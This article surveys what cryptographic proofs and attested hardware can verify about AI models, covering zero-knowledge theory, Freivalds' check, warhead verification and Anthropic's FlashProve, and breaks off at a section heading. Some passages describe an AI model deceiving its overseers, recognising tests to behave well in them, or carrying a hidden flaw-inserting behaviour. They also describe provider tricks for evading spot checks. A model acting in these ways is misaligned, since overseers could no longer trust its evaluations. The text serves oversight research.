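# What cryptographic proofs can and cannot verify about AI systems

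## What a cryptographic proof can take over from a trusted overseer

A cryptographic proof is a piece of data, or an exchange of messages, that lets one party convince another that a computation gave a certain result. The second party does not have to repeat the computation or see the secret data used in it. Cryptographers worked out the theory in the 1980s. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence, where developers make claims about their models but keep much of the evidence secret, including the models' weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Developers guard them closely because anyone with a copy could run the model.

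An *overseer* is anyone who must decide whether to rely on an AI developer or system, such as a regulator, auditor, treaty partner or customer. Some of an overseer's questions concern a *specified computation*, a procedure defined precisely enough for a machine to check whether someone carried it out. Examples are whether a particular model produced a particular answer, and whether the developer ran the agreed test and got the score it reported. Other questions concern a *safety property*, a claim about how a system will behave or what it aims at. One of the hardest is whether a model has *deceptive goals*, aims that it pursues while misleading its overseers about them. Cryptography works well for specified computations, but how much it helps with safety properties depends on what exactly a proof replaces.

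### The trusted third party

Two people who distrust each other can still do business if both trust a third. In *The God Protocols* (1997), Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract", imagined the ideal third party as a deity. Everyone sends God their inputs, and God computes the result and returns it. Nobody learns more about the others' inputs than the result reveals. In one of Szabo's examples, Alice submits a bid and Bob an asking price, and God only has to compute whether the bid is higher. If it is not, they part without revealing their figures to each other.

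In 1987, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *How to Play Any Mental Game* proved that a group can run a program M on their secret inputs without a trusted party. A trusted party would collect the inputs, run M in private and announce the output. The group can get the same output by exchanging messages among themselves, while each member learns only what the output and their own input imply. If M adds up the inputs, for example, each member learns only the total of the others' inputs. The theorem assumes that a certain kind of one-way function exists. If cheats may depart from the protocol in any way they like, it also requires that fewer than half of the parties cheat.

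The result covers practically any program, but somebody has to supply the program, because the method of Goldreich and colleagues takes a description of it as input. Szabo counted this among three limitations of such protocols, along with speed (in some cases one arithmetic operation per network message) and a trade-off between privacy, fairness and fault tolerance. He also wrote that a protocol accomplishes only what its algorithm and inputs specify, so it cannot replace human third parties where they provide insight or knowledge that a computer cannot, such as a lawyer's advice on how to draft the contract.

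A protocol can likewise take over the parts of an auditor's work that someone could write a program for, such as adding up the columns, applying a fixed rule to the total and keeping the client's figures confidential. Szabo also foresaw this in his idea of "mutually confidential auditing", in which firms would prove that their books match a transaction log and that the sums are right, without showing the log. But an auditor may also read the same books and suspect that the business makes no sense, and nobody has a program for that. Nor would the proof reveal that the log was false from the start, since the sums would still be right.

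Replacing even the mechanical part of an overseer's work is valuable. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, adopts a proposal to read "trusts" as "is vulnerable to" in the design of a security system. His main example is the certificate authority, the company that vouches for a website's identity. It charged several hundred dollars for a certificate when the security code itself cost a few dollars. In an AI audit, the company being audited pays the auditor, and there is also a weakness that financial audits lack. Garg, Goel and colleagues point out in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* that everyone sees the same balance sheet that the accountants certified, whereas the users of an AI system see only its answers, so a company could swap the model after the audit with little risk that anyone would notice.

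### Prover, verifier and relation

Oversight of a developer usually needs only two parties, a *prover* who makes a claim and supplies the proof, and a *verifier* who checks the proof. The claim involves a public statement x, a secret *witness* w, and a *relation* R(x, w), which is a true-or-false test that a machine can run on x and w. The prover claims to know some w for which R(x, w) is true.

If someone claims to know the factors of a large number N, then x is N, w is a pair of numbers P and Q, and R is the instruction "check that both are greater than 1, multiply them, and compare the result with N". For an AI model, x might be a fingerprint of the weights, a question and an answer. The witness w is the weights, and R is the instruction "check that the weights have this fingerprint, run the model on the question, and compare the output with the answer". Garg and colleagues call a proof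 of such a claim a "proof of inference", where inference means running a trained model. In both cases R is the *specification*, the exact written condition that the verifier checks the claim against.

The fingerprint in that example is a *commitment*. The prover computes it from the data, normally with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string, so the prover cannot change the data afterwards. If the prover also mixes in random padding, the verifier learns nothing about the data from the string.

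Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, set out what a good proof must achieve. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, except with negligible probability. *Soundness* means that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. The verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses, and does not need to trust the prover or know what program the prover is running. A proof has *zero knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the statement. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted proofs to replace "an angel" or any other trusted party that a protocol would otherwise need to confirm a fact.

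How a proof can convince and still reveal nothing is easiest to see in a small exchange that Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, use as an illustration. Alice claims to know the factors of N. Anyone who knows them can easily compute square roots modulo N, that is, in an arithmetic where numbers start again from zero on reaching N. For everyone else this is very hard. Each round then goes as follows, with all arithmetic modulo N:

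1. Bob picks a number W and sends Alice its square, X.
2. Alice picks a random number R and sends back two numbers, R² and X·R².
3. Bob picks one of the two and asks for its square root.
4. Alice sends the root, and Bob squares it to check.

An impostor can choose the two numbers so that she knows one of the roots. She cannot know both, because dividing one by the other would give her a root of X, which she cannot compute. Each round therefore exposes her with probability one half, and after twenty rounds her chance of going undetected is below one in a million. Bob sees either a random number or a root masked by a random number, and neither helps him find the factors.

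Proofs of this kind exist for far more than factoring. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, a later paper by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP is, roughly, the class of statements for which a machine can check a witness quickly. So once somebody has written a relation that is quick to check, a zero-knowledge proof for it exists in principle, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. A widely used modern form is the *zkSNARK*, a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover sends in a single message and the verifier can check quickly. Garg and colleagues say its main drawback is that it is slow to generate.

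A proof can show that a statement is true, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their definition does not require the prover to convince anyone that a false statement is false. A developer who produces no proof may have something to hide, or may have decided that the proof costs too much.

### Attestation by a chip

Protected hardware can support the same sort of claim with less computation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a chip. When a program runs in the protected part, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs an *attestation*, a statement of the form "the program with this fingerprint ran on this data and gave this output". The overseer checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. Like a proof, an attestation concerns an exactly specified computation and does not show whether that computation was the right one to run.

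A proof's soundness rests on mathematics and the verifier's random choices, while an attestation is trustworthy only if the manufacturer built the chip as described and nobody has since extracted the key or tampered with the hardware. Szabo thought relying on the manufacturer was a good trade-off on the whole. His example was Hal Finney's digital-money server, which ran on a secure circuit board so that users could check its code remotely. They still had to trust the board's maker, but the maker was separate from the person who ran the server. In AI, that separation disappears when a developer designs its own chips, as Google does. Even where it exists, a treaty partner may not accept a chip from the other side's industry.

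### A worked example: checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A verifier who checks those products has checked most of the model's work, and in the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this with little computation.

Suppose the prover says that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. Recomputing AB by the standard method takes n³ multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the verifier instead picks a random vector r of n numbers, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if A(Br) and Cr agree. Each of these three products takes n² multiplications, so the check takes 3n² in total. For n = 4,096, a plausible size for a layer in a language model, that is about 5 × 10⁷ multiplications, while the full product takes about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, some 1,365 times as many.

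A correct product always passes, but a wrong one can pass by chance. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) gives a small example. Let A and B both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that their product is also the identity, and suppose the prover offers a C whose rows are both (0, 1). The difference AB − C has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). If r = (1, 1), the entries of the top row cancel in (AB − C)r, and the verifier misses the error. If r = (1, 0), they don't cancel, and the verifier rejects C.

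If the verifier draws the entries of r from only 0 and 1, two of the four possible vectors miss this error, a failure rate of one half. If the verifier instead draws them from a finite field with p elements, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p, the check misses the error only when the two entries of r are equal, which has probability 1/p. For a wrong product of any size, the probability of a miss is at most 1/p. This is because the difference AB − C has a nonzero entry, and once every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies it, at most one of the p values for the remaining entry makes that row of (AB − C)r zero. *VeriML* (2019), an early system for proving that a machine-learning service did its work, notes that typical zkSNARKs use a field whose elements are 254 bits long. With a field that large, a single check misses a wrong product with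 probability below 10⁻⁷⁶.

*VeriML* runs Freivalds' check inside the proof, which cuts the multiplications needed for a matrix product from n³ to n². This saves a lot of work, because each multiplication in a zkSNARK takes the prover far more computation than an ordinary one. The paper gives an error rate of 1/(s+1)^β for a network with β matrix products, where s sets the size of the field. That rate is too low, because it applies only to a prover who gets all β products wrong. A prover who falsifies one product and computes the rest honestly faces only one check that can fail. The correction has no practical effect in a field this large.

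More importantly, the prover must commit to C before anyone draws r. If the prover in the 2 × 2 example had known that r would be (1, 1), it could have chosen that false C and been certain to pass. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which uses the check to review a matrix product that a language model proposes, therefore fixes A, B and C before the review begins.

Several complications arise in real networks.

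- **Secret weights.** The verifier needs A and B to run the check, and in a commercial model one of them holds the weights. As *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out, a commitment to the weights is not enough to compute with. The verifier needs the weights, or a further proof that the prover carried out the check on the committed ones.
- **One answer at a time.** When a model generates text for a single user, each layer multiplies a matrix by one vector, and *Maverick* (2026) notes that Freivalds' check then costs as much as the computation itself. *Slalom* (2018) gets round this by handling inputs in batches. It also exploits the fact that the weights W do not change between questions: the verifier can compute Ws once for a secret random vector s, and afterwards needs only about 2n multiplications for each new input. In *Slalom* the verifier is a protected chip, which hands the heavy arithmetic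 to a faster processor that it does not trust.
- **Rounding.** Neural networks normally run on floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step, so A(Br) and Cr will differ slightly even when the prover is honest. The verifier must then tolerate small differences, and small falsifications can hide among them. The exact bound holds only over a field, into which the prover has to translate the network first.
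- **Real running time.** *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the check on three kinds of chip, with ten repetitions. Its cost relative to the full product fell as the matrices grew, as the theory predicts. The relative cost was higher in BF16, a 16-bit number format, because the chips have special circuits for large matrix products that the thin products in the check use poorly. The ratio of 1,365 therefore overstates the saving in time.

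These are all engineering problems, and researchers have made progress on each. Solving them doesn't change the claim being proved, which is that AB = C. The check would give the same result whether A held the weights of a harmless model or a dangerous one.

### A case outside AI: comparing nuclear warheads

Arms control faced a similar problem before AI did. When a state that has promised to dismantle warheads presents objects for inspection, the inspectors want to know that the objects are warheads, but the state will not let them learn how its warheads are built. The traditional answer was an "information barrier", a sealed device that takes the sensitive measurement and shows only a green or red light. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) describes such a device as a trusted third party in a box. The host state usually supplies the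 box, and it is then very hard for the inspectors to establish that it contains no hidden switch.

In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without taking the sensitive measurement, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They published a developed version in *Nature* in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. Before the inspection, the host privately loads each detector in a bank with an agreed total minus the count that a genuine warhead would produce. The inspectors then shine neutrons through the object onto the detectors. If the object is genuine, every detector reaches the agreed total, and the inspectors see a flat grey image that carries no information about the design. If the object differs, a pattern appears in the image.

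A host could prepare a false preload to match a false warhead. To catch this, the inspectors have the host present several preloaded sets of detectors, then randomly assign the sets to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead they already accept as real. The host must fix the preloads before the random choice, just as the prover in Freivalds' check must fix C before the random vector is chosen. With two objects, a cheating host escapes detection half the time, and each repetition halves that chance.

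In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes. An object identical to the reference gave the flat result, and three altered patterns stood out clearly. A fourth, with a single aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a weaker signal (P = 0.013), and the team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small. They also calculated that if a mismatched object passes a single measurement one time in ten, a host who presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference escapes detection 19% of the time in one round. Because physical measurements are noisy, making the test more reliable at catching fakes takes more neutrons and more hours of measurement.

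The protocol establishes that the objects match. A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in 2014, and Marleau and colleagues reported the result. The panel admired the inspectors' delayed choice but observed that somebody must first authenticate the reference warhead by other means. Otherwise, every object the host had ever declared could match and all could be equivalent to an empty container. A Princeton University news report on the project described one suggested remedy, which is to let the inspectors pick some of the warheads from deployed missiles. At least some deployed warheads must be real, so if all the objects match, all are real. This argument is sensible, but its main premise comes from how states behave with their missiles, not from the neutron counts.

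Suppose a developer proves to an overseer that the model now serving customers has the same weights as the model that passed a safety review last spring. Even a flawless proof gives the overseer only as much reason to trust the current model as the review itself provided.

### The argument in premises

The limit that runs through these cases can be put as a short argument.

1. A cryptographic proof certifies only that a relation holds, and someone must fix that relation before the proof begins.
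2. Nobody has written a relation that a machine can check and whose truth would establish that a capable AI system has no deceptive goals.
3. Proofs can therefore reach only *proxies* for that property, measurable quantities that people use in its place, such as the score on a test for lying.

The claim about proofs is nearly true by definition. Thaler's university course on proof systems, *COSC 544*, describes a proof system as its verification procedure, which determines what counts as a convincing proof. A developer could try to get around this by including human judgement in the relation being proved, for example by proving that five named experts each signed a statement that the model is honest. That relation can be checked, but the proof certifies only the signatures, so the overseer still has to trust the experts.

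An overseer could verify that a system has no deceptive goals without defining deception, if some checkable fact about the system ruled such goals out. Such facts exist for trivial systems. For example, a program that prints the same word whatever the input has no deceptive goals. Nobody has found such a fact for the general-purpose models that overseers worry about. Even an exact definition might not be enough. "The model never does X on any input" can be a precise condition, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of a thousand pieces each. That is too many to test, so the prover would first have to find a much shorter witness, such as a mathematical proof about the weights.

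The argument can be disputed at two points, and one is whether this will remain true. Cryptography does not rule out a suitable relation. The premise describes only what people currently know how to write down, and several groups are trying to extend that. Engineers have written exact safety properties for narrow systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, researchers in the "guaranteed-safe AI" programme hope to extend the approach, and others have proposed definitions of deception. If any of this work produced a checkable condition that ruled out deceptive goals, the conclusion would fail, and the existing theory of proofs would apply to the new condition without modification. Much work remains, since even the less ambitious requirements in current law lack technical detail. Garg and colleagues find that AI regulations in several jurisdictions share demands such as high-quality training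 data, and mark the technical details of all of them as "unspecified".

The other point of dispute is whether proxies are enough. Overseers in other fields accept them. Warhead inspectors have often preferred to check a few agreed attributes, such as the presence of plutonium above a minimum mass, because this avoids the need for a classified reference object. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the parties have agreed on the thresholds, the host knows exactly which ways of cheating will go undetected. An AI developer who knows which score the overseer will look at is in the same position, even if a proof shows that the score is genuine. The overseer can reduce this problem somewhat by requiring the developer to commit to the weights and then drawing the test questions at random, which prevents the developer from tailoring the model to those questions. This does not protect against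 a model that recognises tests in general and behaves well in them.

How much of this uncertainty to accept is a political judgement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what AI policy can learn from arms control, recalls the negotiations of early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the parties bargained over inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that would have needed the inspections.

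## Proving which model gave an answer: Anthropic's FlashProve

People who send a question to a commercial language model over the internet have no direct way of knowing which model wrote the reply. The provider, or a routing service that forwards customers' questions to several developers, could use a cheaper model than the one it advertises. An intruder on the server could also alter the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that judging from the output alone is unreliable, even when the responses are good.

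Outside evaluators have a related problem. They need to know whether the model a developer gave them to test is the one customers are getting. *AViD Workshop 2026*, by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that workshop participants gave this case considerable attention because test results may no longer hold once a developer modifies the model. Participants also thought developers had their own reason to want such a check, since it would expose tampering by insiders.

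Running a model again and comparing the replies may not show whether that model gave the original answer. This requires the model's weights, which are usually secret, and even with the weights the replies may differ. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every possible next token. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, even for people who run the model on their own hardware. One reason is that chips round their results and can add the same numbers in different orders. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) − 1,000 gives 0, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000, while (1,000 − 1,000) + 4 gives 4. Where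 two tokens have nearly equal scores, such differences may change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the text.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that uses a zkSNARK to prove which model weights produced a reply. Its authors include researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the release as intermediate progress.

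### From the weights to the proof

FlashProve works in four steps.

1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it. It does this once per model.
2. The provider runs the model and sends the user the reply.
3. Afterwards, a graphics processor (GPU) produces a proof that the committed weights gave those tokens.
4. The user checks the proof against the commitment on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

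Making the proof after the text is complete saves a lot of work. The prover already has every token, so it can process all the positions together, as a model does when it first reads a prompt. The tokens' vectors then form a matrix, which makes shortcuts like Freivalds' check worthwhile. That check saves nothing while a model is writing one token at a time. FlashProve also proves several requests in one batch.

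### Turning a transformer into equations

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, stacks of layers that multiply vectors by weight matrices and apply a few other functions in between. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of the DeepSeek model. It covers matrix multiplication, normalisation (rescaling a vector to a standard size), softmax (turning scores into proportions that add up to one) and SiLU (a smooth curve applied to each number). A zkSNARK works with whole numbers in a finite field, so the prover must express all of these operations as equations over those numbers.

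Matrix products translate directly into equations, but rounding takes more care. Suppose a network multiplies 37 by 52 to get 1,924 and must then divide by 16 to keep the numbers small. The prover supplies a quotient of 120 and a remainder of 4, and the verifier checks that 1,924 = 16 × 120 + 4. But a cheating prover could offer a quotient of 500 and a remainder of −6,076, which also satisfies the equation, and −6,076 is a valid number in a finite field. The proof must therefore also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. If the equations omit this condition, the prover can replace the result of that step with almost anything.

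For nonlinear functions such as SiLU, many systems use a table that lists the correct output for every possible input, and the prover shows that its input and output appear together in a row of the table. With 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows. To prove that the model chose the token with the highest score, the prover can subtract every other token's score from the chosen token's score and show that no result is negative.

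The result is a long list of numbers that must satisfy a long list of equations. FlashProve checks this with an *interactive oracle proof*, a protocol in which the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen positions of what the prover has written. Such sampling would usually miss a single false number, so the prover first encodes the list so that changing one number changes most of the encoding. For example, the numbers 3 and 5 can be extended along a straight line to give 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15. If the prover changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, which differs everywhere except the first position. A verifier who reads one of the seven positions at random therefore notices the change with probability 6/7. Real systems use the same method, called a Reed–Solomon code, with polynomials of much higher degree.

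Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that hash functions turn this interactive protocol into a proof that the prover can send in a single message. The prover commits to the encoded list with a hash function. It then hashes the commitment and uses the output, in place of the verifier's random choices, to decide which positions to open. A cheating prover could try one false list after another until the hash picked positions that didn't expose it, so the chance of success per attempt must be extremely small. At a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸, a common target, a prover that made a trillion attempts a second for a year would succeed with a probability of about one in 10¹⁹.

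The resources needed for a proof also depend on the model's design. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing step chooses a few of them for each token. Llama 4 Maverick, the open-weight model from Meta that Anthropic used, has 400 billion parameters (individual weights), but only about 17 billion are used for any one token. The prover's work grows with this smaller number. All 400 billion weights still have to be stored, and at 4 bits each they take up about 200 gigabytes, more than the GPU in Anthropic's test could hold. FlashProve therefore keeps them in the computer's main memory and feeds them to the GPU one layer at a time.

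### Speed and cost

Anthropic ran the prover on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, together with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of main memory. Razzaq and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give these figures:

| Step | Result on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
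| Proving one request at a time | 17 tokens per second |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | about 72 times overall, about 94 times at the heaviest load |

At these speeds, a user who wants a proof straight away waits about a minute for a full-length request. In a batch of 24, the wait is nearly four minutes, but the GPU gets through six times as much text per minute, finishing a proof about every nine seconds. Checking takes much less computation, and three processor threads can keep up with the GPU. The proofs are large relative to the text, since 1,024 tokens of English take up only about four kilobytes.

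The main obstacle is GPU time, because a provider that proved every reply would need roughly 70 to 95 GPUs making proofs for each GPU that answers customers. No commercial service is likely to accept that, but an overseer can check a random sample instead. Suppose a provider secretly answers 1% of requests with a cheaper model. If the overseer picks 300 replies at random and demands proofs, the chance that the sample includes at least one from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the provider cannot prove that such a reply came from the right model. Proving 300 full-length requests takes a single H100 about 46 minutes. The provider must commit to its record of replies before the overseer picks the sample, because otherwise it could rerun the chosen requests on the right model.

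Spot checks of this kind currently cannot cover long requests, because FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, perhaps 750 words. Customers routinely submit much longer documents, and a provider could evade the checks by substituting another model only for those.

Earlier systems were far slower. According to Constantin, the only previous proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or 51 seconds per token. FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster in batches and 900 times faster on a single request, although differences in hardware may account for part of that. Systems for smaller models were also slow. dcolley's informal survey, *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026), lists a 2024 system called zkLLM that needed about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites another that took 150 seconds per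 token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* estimated that zero-knowledge checks took thousands of times as much computation as ordinary inference. It proposed a method about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system, but with weaker guarantees.

noze also reports that another system, Attestable, proves 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. Multiplying tokens per second by the parameters active for each token gives about 1.6 trillion for Attestable and 1.9 trillion for FlashProve. By this rough measure, the two are close, and FlashProve succeeds with a 400-billion-parameter model largely because most of that model's parameters aren't used for each token.

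### Which computation the proof covers

Somebody has to settle several details before a machine can check the claim "this model gave this answer," and each detail affects what an overseer can conclude.

Anthropic proved replies from a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, but the ordinary service in the cost comparison ran the model in FP8, an 8-bit format. Rounding weights to fewer bits changes them, so the two versions have different commitments and can answer the same question differently. A proof about the 4-bit version is therefore not evidence about a service that runs the 8-bit version.

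What a proof establishes also depends on which text counts as the input. Providers often put their own instructions before the user's question, and the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. If the relation lets the provider keep part of the input secret, a proof can be valid even when a hidden instruction tells the model to recommend the provider's own products. To rule this out, an overseer needs a relation that fixes the whole input, or at least a separate commitment to the hidden part.

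Many services pick each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the model's scores. A provider that controls the random numbers could generate a hundred replies, send the one it prefers and give a valid proof that the committed weights produced it. The protocol can prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance, for instance by deriving them from the user's request and a secret number the provider has already committed to.

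Greedy decoding avoids random numbers but runs into the rounding problem. If the relation requires one exact form of arithmetic, an honest provider whose chips round differently will sometimes fail. If it instead accepts any token whose score is close enough to the highest, a reply with 20 near-ties between two tokens could have more than a million acceptable versions. Most of the differences would be harmless, but "yes" and "no" can also have nearly equal scores. Anyone relying on FlashProve should look for these rules in the protocol specification that comes with the code.

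### The proof about the proof system

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that the team wrote its main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step of a proof.

According to Pogorelec, the team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier is meant for everyday use, and it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. That agreement is weaker evidence than a theorem, because an attacker would look for malformed proofs that the tests missed. For an important decision, an overseer can run the slow verifier as well.

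The prover has not been formally verified. This hardly matters to the overseer, since soundness has to hold against any prover, including a malicious one. It matters more to the developer, because zero knowledge depends on the prover masking the secret values correctly, and a bug in the masking could leak information about the weights.

FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and Anthropic does not promise that the three match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper's claims. The release includes an interactive visualiser to help with this.

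Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, shows how easily such a statement can go wrong. It gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

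The mistake in that example would soon be found, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake in a soundness theorem can be harder to spot. Suppose the theorem assumed something about the hash function that no real hash function satisfies, or defined "the model's output" in a way that left out the choice of the final token. People could still prove it and Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would guarantee less than its readers believed. Xena looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 and found about 38 where the code did not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Lean's kernel also had a soundness bug this year, so relying on a proof requires some trust in the checker too.

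The amount that people have to audit can be manageable. Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's authors, had earlier used Claude to formalise the security theorems of VEIL, a different proof tool. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, he writes that people had to audit about a thousand lines. He considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for peer review.

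Researchers can also narrow the gap between theorem and running code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol directly for the machine code that processors execute. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the kernel checked, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions. A similar effort could tie FlashProve's C++ verifier to its soundness theorem. People would then have to take much less on trust about the code, but they would still have to interpret the theorem's statement correctly.

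### Hash functions and the December 2026 statement

A zkSNARK's soundness theorem holds only if certain computations are too hard for a cheating prover. FlashProve relies on hash functions, so its soundness requires that nobody can find two sets of data with the same hash, and that the hash is unpredictable enough to stand in for the verifier's random choices. Razzaq reports that Anthropic considers the design secure against quantum computers. Many other zkSNARKs rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break.

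Hash-based proofs also need a mathematical guarantee that random sampling will detect a badly encoded list. Mathematicians don't yet know how strong a guarantee they can prove. In its *better codes challenge* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation invites people to use AI agents to work on one such problem about Reed–Solomon codes and raise the bound that Lean has checked towards 128 bits, meaning an error probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. Designers who want small proofs may be tempted to assume a better bound than anyone has proved. Such an assumption has to appear explicitly in a Lean theorem, which is another reason to read the theorem's statement.

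AI systems have become good at finding flaws in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. A Claude model found the attack, which effectively halved the scheme's key strength, in about 60 hours. The model also improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, by less than a factor of ten. This is a small loss, since a factor of ten removes only a little over 3 bits from a 128-bit security level.

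The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports a more serious problem. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected.

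The statement doesn't imply that FlashProve's proofs are unsound. It is even mildly reassuring, because one of those post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built entirely from standard hash functions, and a serious break of those functions would probably have affected the scheme. This reassurance doesn't cover nonstandard hash functions such as Poseidon, which many proof systems use because its hashes take little computation to prove. An overseer should therefore check which hash function a prover uses.

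The statement may matter more for how users check the provider's commitment than for the proof itself. Users have to download the commitment and usually rely on ordinary internet signatures to know that it is genuine. If the weaknesses affect those signatures, an attacker could supply a false commitment along with valid proofs for a different model.

The soundness of a zkSNARK depends on the prover being unable to break the underlying cryptography, but the companies that know about the new weaknesses are among those an overseer might ask for proofs. A US regulator can ask its own government which algorithms are involved, but a customer or a foreign treaty partner may get no answer and have to take the companies' word that their discoveries don't compromise the proofs.

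### What a valid proof establishes

If all of this holds, a valid proof establishes that weights with the published fingerprint, run on the stated input by the specified procedure, gave the stated output. It does not verify the model's name, so a provider could commit to a cheap model from the start, publish its fingerprint under an expensive model's name, and still produce valid proofs. Evaluators can help by demanding proofs while they test a model and publishing its fingerprint, so that customers can compare it with the one used to verify their own proofs.

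An output with a valid proof may still be wrong. If the committed model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the provider can prove that the model gave that answer as easily as if it were correct. Similarly, if someone has trained a model to insert a security flaw into any program it writes for a particular customer, each flawed program could come with a valid proof that the committed weights produced it. The proof would help investigators after the damage, since the provider could hardly blame a different model, but the customer would have had no warning.

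## Certifying a test result: proofs and protected hardware

An *evaluation* is a fixed set of tests run on a model to measure an ability or a tendency, such as how often it gives toxic answers. Overseers rely heavily on evaluation scores, which often come from the developer. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say they worked solely from Anthropic's report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Reviewers who have only the developer's report can criticise its reasoning, but they have to trust its scores.

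The claim "this model scored S on this evaluation" is a good candidate for a proof because each step in computing the score can be specified exactly. FlashProve can already certify that a given model gave a given answer. Certifying a score requires doing this for every question in the evaluation, then also proving that the answers were marked by a stated rule and the marks added up to S.

### Proving every answer

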